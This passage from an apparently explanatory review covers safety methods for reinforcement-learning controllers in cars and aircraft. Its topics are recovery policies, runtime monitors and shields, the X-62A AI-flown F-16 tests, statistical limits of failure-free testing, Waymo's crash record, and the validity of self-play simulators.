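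5. Keep updating all three networks with the new data.

Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel, Thananjeyan and colleagues don't require a return to the starting point, which they consider impractical or inefficient for many tasks. Their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state with low estimated risk.

The experiments compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe RL methods on six simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or lifting one block without toppling its neighbours. Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored three times higher on a real surgical robot arm, which had to reach a target to within 2 mm without touching obstacles, though this test had only three training runs per method. Recovery RL needed both the early examples and the relabelling in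 step 4. Without the relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the system could call a human supervisor at that point instead. For a robot arm that can pause, this may work. For a fast car, it suggests that the warning can come too late. One possible cause is the discount factor in the risk estimate:

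Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the present state is a violation and 0 otherwise. Discounting hides distant harm here as it does in a cost budget. With γ at 0.8, say, a certain crash six steps ahead counts as only 0.26. If the threshold is 0.3, the task policy keeps control until the crash is five steps away, even if the car needed ten steps to brake. The method has no formal guarantee, and establishing one is among the goals that Thananjeyan and colleagues set for later work.

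### Checking the way back before each action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a backup controller that an engineer has designed beforehand. This controller has an invariant set, a region in which it can keep the system indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the system can take one action from the learned policy, then follow the backup controller and reach this region within N steps, without breaking a limit on the way.

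A Gaussian process learns how the system moves. Before each action, the program predicts the next N steps and draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to allow for error. The program permits the learned policy's action only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the safety argument does not depend on the policy.

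The table gives results at the end of training for four of the ten tasks, averaged over five training runs. "Safe" is the estimated probability of staying within the limits.

| Task | Goodall's method: return | Safe | CPO: return | Safe | PPO-Lagrangian: return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley, wall on one side | 91.3 | 100% | −30.4 | 99.5% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 30.7 | 100% | 152.0 | 98.0% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
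| Route past an obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 15.3 | 93.9% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 100% | 1,005 | 97.6% | 624 | 0% |

Goodall's method had an advantage in the comparison because neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian had a backup controller. Even so, its perfect record on all ten tasks is far better than the results of methods that limit average cost. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its own errors properly, so a learner on real hardware would be least protected at the start.

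The hopping robot's perfect record is entirely due to the backup controller, because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot's return of 1,000 came from staying upright for 1,000 steps, with nothing for moving forward. Goodall acknowledges that results depend critically on the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and that finding large invariant sets for complex machines is an open problem. The difficulty is milder for the moving cart, where the shielded policy earned a fifth of CPO's return.

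The guarantee adds up the risk permitted at each step. For the hopping robot this was 1 in 10,000, which allows a 10% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. Reducing that chance to 1 in a billion would require a limit of 1 in a trillion per step. The program could apply this limit without extra simulation because it uses a formula for the normal distribution. But the ellipsoids would then extend about seven standard deviations from the prediction, and the formula is accurate there only if real errors follow a normal distribution that far out.

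### Starting without a backup controller

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns a safety filter without needing a backup controller or a known safe region. The designer supplies a definition of failure and some initial data. The program uses the data to train several networks to predict how the system moves, and it treats a prediction as uncertain where the networks disagree. It then trains the filter in simulations that use these networks, with a reward of 1 for each step that avoids both failure and uncertainty and a large penalty for entering either.

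In each state, the filter allows some actions and forbids the rest, and it replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. The control policy then learns on the real system with this filter in place. Its experience improves the model, whose predictions become reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

The paper tests the method on two simulated machines, with ten training runs each. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods, it reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100. On a task where a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the limits of its track, each run had at most one failure, and the method had the highest return of the safe methods. On the other task, a two-legged walker, its return equaled PPO-Lagrangian's. The walker has 17 state variables, far too many for a reachability grid. A version without any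 safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks.

These counts begin after every method has had its initial experience, so they exclude the collection of the first data. The region of reliable predictions also grew less for the walker than for the cart, and the paper lists exploration in complex systems as a limitation. The filter protects the real machine only where the learned model is accurate. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction about ice, for example, the program detects no uncertainty.

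### Where a car can return to

The designated safe condition for a car is normally a stop. This is the mitigated risk condition of the UN rules, which engineers have long called a minimal risk condition. A stop suits the theory well because a parked car with its brake on stays still without further control.

Stopping suits other road users less well. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that the US regulator is pressing developers over driverless cars that get in the way of emergency services. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that in the same month Waymo robotaxis idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. A waiting robotaxi still uses power, so these stops were recoverable only until the batteries ran out. *Waymo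 is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations for which they have no set response as the company expands to more cities. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will sometimes stop somewhere nobody planned for.

The UN rules leave much of this open. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A car that stopped on a railway crossing could therefore count as a successful fallback. According to another GlobalAutoRegs summary, the UK's open questions in September included how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow it.

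A stricter definition, such as a stop outside the traffic lanes with enough charge to move on, would prevent some of these problems, but it would make fewer states recoverable. On a long bridge without a hard shoulder, a car might have nowhere within reach to make such a stop, and the policy would have to account for that before the car drives onto the bridge.

### Where an aircraft can return to

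An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, because its wings need airspeed to produce enough lift. It also needs somewhere to land within reach, and height that it can exchange for speed or distance if an engine fails. Suppose a small single-engine aeroplane glides nine metres forward for every metre it descends. From 1,000 m above the ground, it can reach a field 9 km away in still air. If it glides at 35 m/s into a 10 m/s headwind, its range falls to about 6.4 km. A policy that always stays above its altitude floor can therefore still leave the recoverable states by flying so far over a forest that no landing site is within gliding range.

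The safe condition can also change during a flight. A pilot can abandon the take-off until the aircraft reaches its decision speed. Above that speed, too little runway remains to stop, and it is safer to take off even if an engine has failed. For a hovering helicopter, the heights from which it can recover after an engine failure fall into two separate ranges. It can settle onto the ground from a few metres up, and from several hundred metres up it can descend fast enough to keep its rotor turning and then land. At around 50 m, it may be unable to do either.

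An aircraft must also return to a safe condition before its fuel runs out. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their constraint can require a return within a fixed number of steps instead of eventually, and flight needs this stricter version. Aviation rules already set a similar limit by requiring an airliner with two engines to stay within an hour's flight of a suitable airport, calculated at its speed on one engine, unless the operator has special approval. A learned policy would have to respect such a limit using current information about weather and closures, because fog can close an airport that is within range.

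## Monitors and backup controllers around a learned policy

An aircraft within gliding range of a runway is recoverable, but it still has to turn towards the runway in time, and a learned policy may fail to do that. Runtime assurance adds a separate monitor, which checks every action the policy proposes, and a backup controller, which overrides those that would lead to harm. The safety guarantee comes from these two components, which engineers can keep simple enough to verify.

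The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case in which the unreliable controller was a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

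Auto GCAS works without a model of the pilot, and a monitor around a neural network can likewise work without modeling how the network makes decisions. A developer can therefore retrain the policy without verifying the monitor again. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should supplement, not replace, confidence in the main controller.

### The Simplex switch

The Simplex switch either passes on the policy's action unchanged or replaces it with the backup controller's action. It needs a backup set, a region in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this may be standing still in a safe place, and for an aeroplane, flying in a circle in clear air. At every step, the switch does the following:

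1. Read the current state x and the policy's proposed action u.
2. Predict the next state, x′ = F(x, u), where F is a model of how the system moves.
3. Simulate the backup controller from x′ for N steps.
4. If the simulated run stays within all limits and ends in the backup set, carry out u. Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

Suppose the car from the previous section again approaches a wall at 20 m/s. Its backup controller brakes at 8 m/s², which stops the car in 25 m. The switch checks the gap ten times a second, so the car travels 2 m between checks at this speed. If the policy commands a constant speed when the wall is 28 m away, the switch allows it because the gap at the next check will be 26 m, which is still enough to stop. At 26 m, holding speed would leave only 24 m at the next check, so the switch activates the backup controller and the car stops 1 m from the wall.

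The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. The switch allows an action only if the next state also has this property. Otherwise, the backup follows a path that already passed the check. Goodall's shield, described in the previous section, applies the same reasoning with a learned model and error margins.

Engineers can also compute the recoverable region in advance, so that step 3 becomes a quick lookup, but this computation is hard for systems with many state variables. Simulating the backup controller during operation avoids it, but longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors. A simulation also checks the system only at separate points in time, so the system could break a limit between checks unless the engineer adds a margin.

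The backup can be another, untrusted neural network that proposes escape plans, provided that the monitor checks each plan. If the network fails to produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. That plan still has to work in the real vehicle, so this arrangement depends heavily on the vehicle model used to check it.

Switching is abrupt, and if control returns to the policy as soon as the check passes again, the car may alternate between full braking and normal driving several times a second. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for instance, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

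### The barrier-function filter

A barrier-function filter changes the policy's action only as much as it has to. The engineer supplies a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At every step, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to

∇h(x) · f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under action u, so the first term of the condition is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A common choice is α(h) = kh. Under this condition, h can't fall on the boundary, so the system can't leave the safe set. Inside the set, h may fall, but the maximum rate decreases as the boundary gets closer.

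For the car, let D be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed. The car needs v²/16 metres to stop, so h = D − v²/16. The condition then limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ 8(kh/v − 1)

With k equal to 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s must not accelerate when it is 45 m from the wall. If it is still going that fast at 35 m, it must brake at 4 m/s², and at 25 m it must brake at the full 8 m/s². With k equal to 2 per second, it can hold its speed until 35 m. A larger k therefore makes the corrections later and harder.

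The filter needs equations of motion, and the calculation is fast if the action enters them linearly. It also needs an h for which, at every state in the safe set, some permitted action satisfies the condition. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding such an h with a large safe set. The choice h = D would fail, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, and by then the car may be too close.

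This version doesn't need a backup controller as long as the model is right. Another version simulates a backup controller, as Simplex does, and limits the action so that the simulated escape stays safe. Both filters and both kinds of Simplex switch need an accurate estimate of the current state.

### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "after stopping at the junction, wait until the cars that arrived earlier have gone". Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", and build a shield from it:

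1. Describe the vehicle and its surroundings as a finite set of states, including any memory that the rule needs, such as which car arrived first.
2. Remove every state that breaks the rule.
3. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state. Repeat until nothing more needs removing.
4. In operation, allow only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

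For example, suppose a car is moving along a row of cells towards a red light. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by one cell per step, and then it moves. It is three cells from the stop line, and its speed is 2. If it speeds up to 3, it will reach the line without crossing it, which doesn't yet break the rule. But its lowest possible speed at the next step is 2, so it would then run the light. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration.

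Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call it preemptive shielding when the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. They left it out of their experiments because they considered other filters more widely applicable and easier to scale. A shield needs a finite model, and the model's size multiplies with every extra vehicle or rule. The shield's safety guarantee holds on the road only if that model includes everything the real vehicle and its surroundings might do.

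### Training with and without a filter

A filter can run during training, after it, or both. If it silently corrects a policy's mistakes during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues tested this with 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They used two learning algorithms and two types of filter, a Simplex switch and a barrier-function filter, each in a precomputed and a simulated version. They trained ten agents for each combination and tested each finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

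In the docking tasks, the spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached its target. The table gives results for the two-dimensional task with the algorithm PPO and a Simplex switch that used a precomputed safe set.

| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps with a violation per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
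| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, agent learns from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success rate drop a lot without the filter. By that test, the agents in the third row are independent, since they docked almost as often without it. But without the filter they broke a limit on about two-thirds of their steps, so they still needed it to be safe.

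Agents trained with the Simplex switch that simulated its backup clearly came to depend on it. When trained without a penalty for interventions, they docked in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. Adding the penalty changed these rates to 73% and 46%, and in three dimensions it removed the gap. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, partly by chance, and that training with a filter always carries this risk.

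The last row of the table is consistent with Recovery RL, whose task policy also did badly when it learned from corrected actions. In the pendulum task, PPO agents that learned from corrected actions kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 on average without it.

Training with a penalty for violations and no filter was consistently among the best methods across the experiments. If training is entirely in simulation, a developer can train with the penalty alone and add the filter for deployment. But the evidence comes from small networks on three fairly simple tasks, and agents trained with the second algorithm, SAC, almost never docked under any training method. Hamilton and colleagues suspect this was partly because the reward settings had been chosen for PPO.

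Later studies have concentrated on the drawbacks of using filters. For instance, the filter of Li and colleagues roughly halved violations at their simulated intersection but also slowed the cars. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) examines a similar trade-off for simulated aircraft flying between waypoints in normal and disturbed conditions. It also measures the extra computation.

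### The X-62A dogfights

The best-known flights by agents trained with reinforcement learning took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, aboard the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified to test flight control systems. The agents came from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned air combat through billions of simulations, with rewards for doing the right thing.

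In simulation, the agents consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have won fights with turns that would damage a real aircraft. The developers had to add structural limits before the agents flew a real jet.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

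During the programme, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Under ordinary development assurance, each change would have required new evidence, but the X-62A's protection system stayed the same. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. It works as a Simplex switch with a person as part of the backup. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

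Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Gray called the agents "completely unproven", so that assessment relied on the safety trips and the pilots. Normal F-16 flying is far more dangerous than airline travel. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, mentioned dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over recent decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

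The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Kohler doesn't report the number of automatic safety trips, which would better indicate how often the agents came close to a limit. The sample of 21 flights is also small. A controller that failed on one flight in ten would have about an 11% chance of completing all 21 without a failure. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned policy can be tested safely on a well-protected aircraft, but much weaker evidence that the policy itself is safe.

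### AI-flown fighters up to 2026

In May 2024, the X-62A flew with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing another jet.

Two further test programmes used the aircraft in April 2026. In the first, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). An agent using a real sensor must cope with its errors, which a simulator may represent badly. The second programme included an agent from an outside supplier and safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user (U.S. Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

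In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet. A conversion kit connects the agent to the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot in the cockpit can take over with a switch. DARPA doesn't state how the agent learned to fly, so this flight may not be an example of reinforcement learning.

These programmes are meant to prepare for aircraft without a pilot on board. In 2024, the US Air Force expected to field more than a thousand such drones within ten years. The drones will need an automatic replacement for the safety pilot, and the flights so far provide little evidence about how well one would work.

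### A hazard analysis before the flight

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies the X-62A or a modified Learjet into formation behind a piloted aircraft. Three layers protect the test aircraft. A barrier-function filter keeps it away from the lead aircraft and inside a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. An envelope monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and load on the airframe. A safety pilot watches everything else and can take over at any time.

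The analysis covers each signal between people, computers and aircraft, and what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late, or active for too long or too short a time. This uncovers problems that can arise even when every part works as designed. For example, the filter doesn't keep the aircraft out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, which is dangerous mainly if the aircraft stays in it. The safety pilot therefore has to know that preventing this is up to them.

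If the filter itself fails, it should send an error signal that automatically returns control to the pilot. This works if the filter can detect its own failure, but a filter that runs normally on a false position won't send the signal.

### Wrong sensor data

In the wall example, suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 m. The switch then brakes when the measured distance is 26 m but the true distance is 24 m, and the car hits the wall at 4 m/s. The switch has followed its algorithm correctly, and the proof still holds for the measured distance. A wider margin would compensate for an error of this size, but not for an obstacle the sensor misses entirely.

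The monitor and the policy often share sensors, so one fault can give both of them wrong data. In the formation flight, the position of the lead aircraft arrives by radio. The hazard analysis by Hobbs and colleagues requires both aircraft to check that each value is plausible, and calls for a contingency plan for data that are missing or too uncertain. These checks catch an absurd altitude more easily than an error of 50 feet.

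A false reading can also make the backup dangerous. If a failed navigation unit gave Auto GCAS the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore prevent it from acting when a system it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

### Conflicting monitors

If an aircraft needs to climb to avoid a hill and descend to avoid another aircraft, two separate monitors would issue opposite commands. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes two ways to deal with this. A modular system handles the most urgent danger first and then the next, as a pilot would, but the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground. An integrated system looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers. It usually finds better solutions, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

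Barrier-function filters can have the same problem. Each limit may allow some action even when no single action satisfies all of them. The tutorial's condition for a workable filter applies to each limit separately, so an engineer with several limits also has to show that they can all be satisfied at once.

Layers of protection can also interfere with one another. In the formation flight, the collision filter might command a turn so hard that the aircraft exceeds the envelope monitor's limits. The monitor would then disconnect both the network and the filter, and the safety pilot would take over in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre. The hazard analysis therefore requires the filter to stay within the monitor's limits, but does not specify how much margin it needs.

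### Needless interventions

Wider margins catch more real dangers but also cause more false alarms. The developers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, for example. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false pull-up.

In 1995, researchers studied when an automatic system should pull an aircraft up by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They decided that an automatic pull-up wasn't a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That leaves little time to allow for errors in the aircraft's position or the terrain map. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller margins and so protects them less.

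An operator can switch off a learned policy's monitor, although the policy itself can't. False alarms may also cause accidents, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If a monitor intervenes all the time, the backup is in effect the main controller, as with Goodall's hopping robot.

### States where no backup works

All these methods assume that the system starts in a state from which it can still avoid harm. An unexpected gust or a change in the limits can make that impossible. In the formation flight, the crew can move the geofence during the test. The hazard analysis therefore requires a check that the aircraft is far enough from the new boundary to stay inside it, and allows the change only while the safety pilot is flying.

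Outside the region, the Simplex backup can no longer prevent a violation, and the barrier-function filter may find no action that meets its condition. The tutorial recommends keeping a backup controller ready for that case and mentions a method that minimises damage when a collision is inevitable. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car hits them at about 12.6 m/s even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s². To prevent the collision, the monitor would have to be designed to account for the possibility of someone standing behind a parked van, and slow the car to about 15 m/s before anyone appears.

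## What testing, simulation and proof can show before deployment

A monitor with a good backup controller removes many of the ways a learned policy can cause harm, but the manufacturer still has to show before release that the whole system is safe enough. The most direct method is to operate the vehicle and count failures. This takes far too long for the failure rates that regulators care about, so developers also use simulation and mathematical proof, which replace some of the driving with assumptions.

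### How much failure-free driving is enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it completes n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 20 hours a day.

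| Rate to demonstrate | Hours without failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 15 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, the EU's indicative criterion for deaths | 30 million | 4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for catastrophic failures of large aircraft | 3 billion | 410 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test programme with one failure needs nearly 60% more hours to support the same claim.

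Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument in the paper that introduced RSS, their formal model of safe driving. They prove that if a car has an accident with probability p per hour, where p is below 0.1, a test of 1/p hours has at least a 13.5% chance of containing no accident. (For small p, the chance is about 37%.) A test with no accidents can't distinguish the car from one that never crashes. They estimate that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would take 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. The 3/n rule gives 90 billion miles for 95% confidence.

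Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that the road test has to start again after any change to the planning software, since the change may have introduced a new failure. Retraining a neural network typically changes most of its weights. The test miles also have to resemble real use, since a developer could otherwise collect them on empty roads. Some developers instead count disengagements, when a human safety driver has to step in. Disengagements are more frequent than accidents, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

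### Waymo's record

Injury crashes happen often enough that their rate can be measured. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

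An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so chance could move the rate by about a quarter, far too little to explain the difference. The reduction varied a lot with the operating domain, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

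Deaths are much harder to assess. Even if nobody had died in those 270 million miles, the 3/n rule would only put the death rate below one per 90 million miles, which is close to the US average for human drivers. The large reduction in serious crashes suggests that deaths have fallen too, but this is an inference from a more common kind of harm. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles come from versions no longer in use.

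On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

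Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. But similar incidents in May had already led to a pause in freeway rides and to corrective measures. The rides gradually resumed from late July, and the cars then drove into construction zones again.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. Construction closures make up a small part of all driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent crash record overall, especially if it happened not to hit anyone. The same is true of the earlier example of a policy that crashes only in heavy rain. California's regulator acted on the behaviour without waiting for it to show up in the crash statistics.

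None of this is direct evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) is safe or unsafe. Waymo researchers have published a method that combines RL with imitation of human drivers, but the crash figures and construction closures involve a complete system of sensors, maps, software and remote support staff, and it is unclear from them how much of the driving comes from RL.

The truck-automation company PlusAI (2026) is more explicit about using RL, saying that its driving system practises difficult encounters by self-play. However, the learned policy only proposes paths, and a separate layer rejects those that fail collision checks and other basic constraints. A good safety record for these trucks would therefore be evidence for the safety of the policy and this layer together.

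### Self-play on a very large scale

The best published results for a driving policy trained entirely by RL come from simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, the system that the Tartu researchers tried to reproduce. The Apple team trained one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Although it was trained without any human driving data, the policy beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks.

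In a long test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km from a study of San Francisco. The policy's average distance is about four times the first figure and 120 times the second.

But the traffic in this test was unusually cooperative, because a copy of the policy drove every other vehicle and the researchers set all the vehicles to prioritize safety. They also reduced the random disturbances and let the policy make decisions more often.

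Results were very different in less cooperative traffic. Waymax, one of the benchmarks, starts from recorded real scenes and uses simple scripted drivers to control the other cars. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 56% of them to the scripted drivers, which sometimes swerved into the policy's car, and 42% to scenes that began with a collision. They count only five as both avoidable and the policy's fault.

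Those scenes total 98 hours, so even the five collisions amount to one in about 20 hours of driving. Among careful copies of itself, the policy went about 153,000 hours between incidents, nearly 8,000 times as long. The Waymax scenes aren't a fair sample of ordinary driving, so the 20-hour figure is not an estimate for real roads. But the gap shows that a simulated incident rate depends strongly on the other drivers.

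Sisask and colleagues found a likely reason in their Tartu simulator. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that was supposed to give way. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the lines that mark who must yield, behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had evidently found their own way of avoiding each other, which works as long as every driver uses it. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

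In Gigaflow's training, up to 5% of the vehicles sometimes failed to see others, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. This should make the policy less dependent on other drivers cooperating, although the designers had to choose which mistakes to include.

At such low incident rates, errors in the simulator become a problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare bugs could account for most of the recorded crashes. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. The team watched videos of the incidents, fixed the bugs, retrained and repeated the process many times. These bugs produced false alarms that the team could review, but a bug that hides one crash in a billion hours leaves no recorded incident to review.

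The tests also gave the policy the positions of nearby objects, so they left out most of what can go wrong with cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the policy would have to transfer to real vehicles before anyone could make claims about physical driving.

### Whether a simulator that works for one policy works for the next

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more basic objection to simulated miles, which is that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. A simulator that is accurate for one policy can be wrong about another. Suppose engineers compare a simulator with reality for one policy and find that the accident rates agree almost perfectly. They then install a new policy that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never did this, so the comparison could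 not show how people would react to it.

The objection is especially strong for RL, because training produces thousands of successive policies and pushes each one towards whatever behaviour earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's flaws.

Later research gives the objection some support. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Simulation creates false confidence when its conditions are easier than real ones, and false alarms when they are harder. The survey cites evidence that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to a physical vehicle.

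Only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one of the four things that matter: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study can show that simulated camera images look realistic without checking whether the simulated car brakes when it would on a real road. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that making a simulator more realistic in one respect doesn't show that its test results are correct.

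However, a simulator only needs to be accurate enough for the task at hand. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, judges credibility this way, much as the UN driving rules do. By this standard, the 2017 objection is too strong for some claims. For example, the braking distance on wet asphalt depends on the tyres, the road and the speed, and hardly at all on which network controls the brake. Braking distances measured with one policy should therefore remain valid for the next.

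The objection is strongest where other people's reactions matter. The rain paper describes a demanding test called statistical realism, which requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in its crash rate, crash types, severity, near misses, speeds, following distances and yielding. But that real traffic consists mostly of people responding to other people, so a simulator could pass this test and still be wrong about how people respond to a car with habits that no human driver has. Engineers can reduce this risk by validating the simulator with several different policies, including ones that drive strangely, but for accidents as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour they would again face the problem of the 3/n rule.

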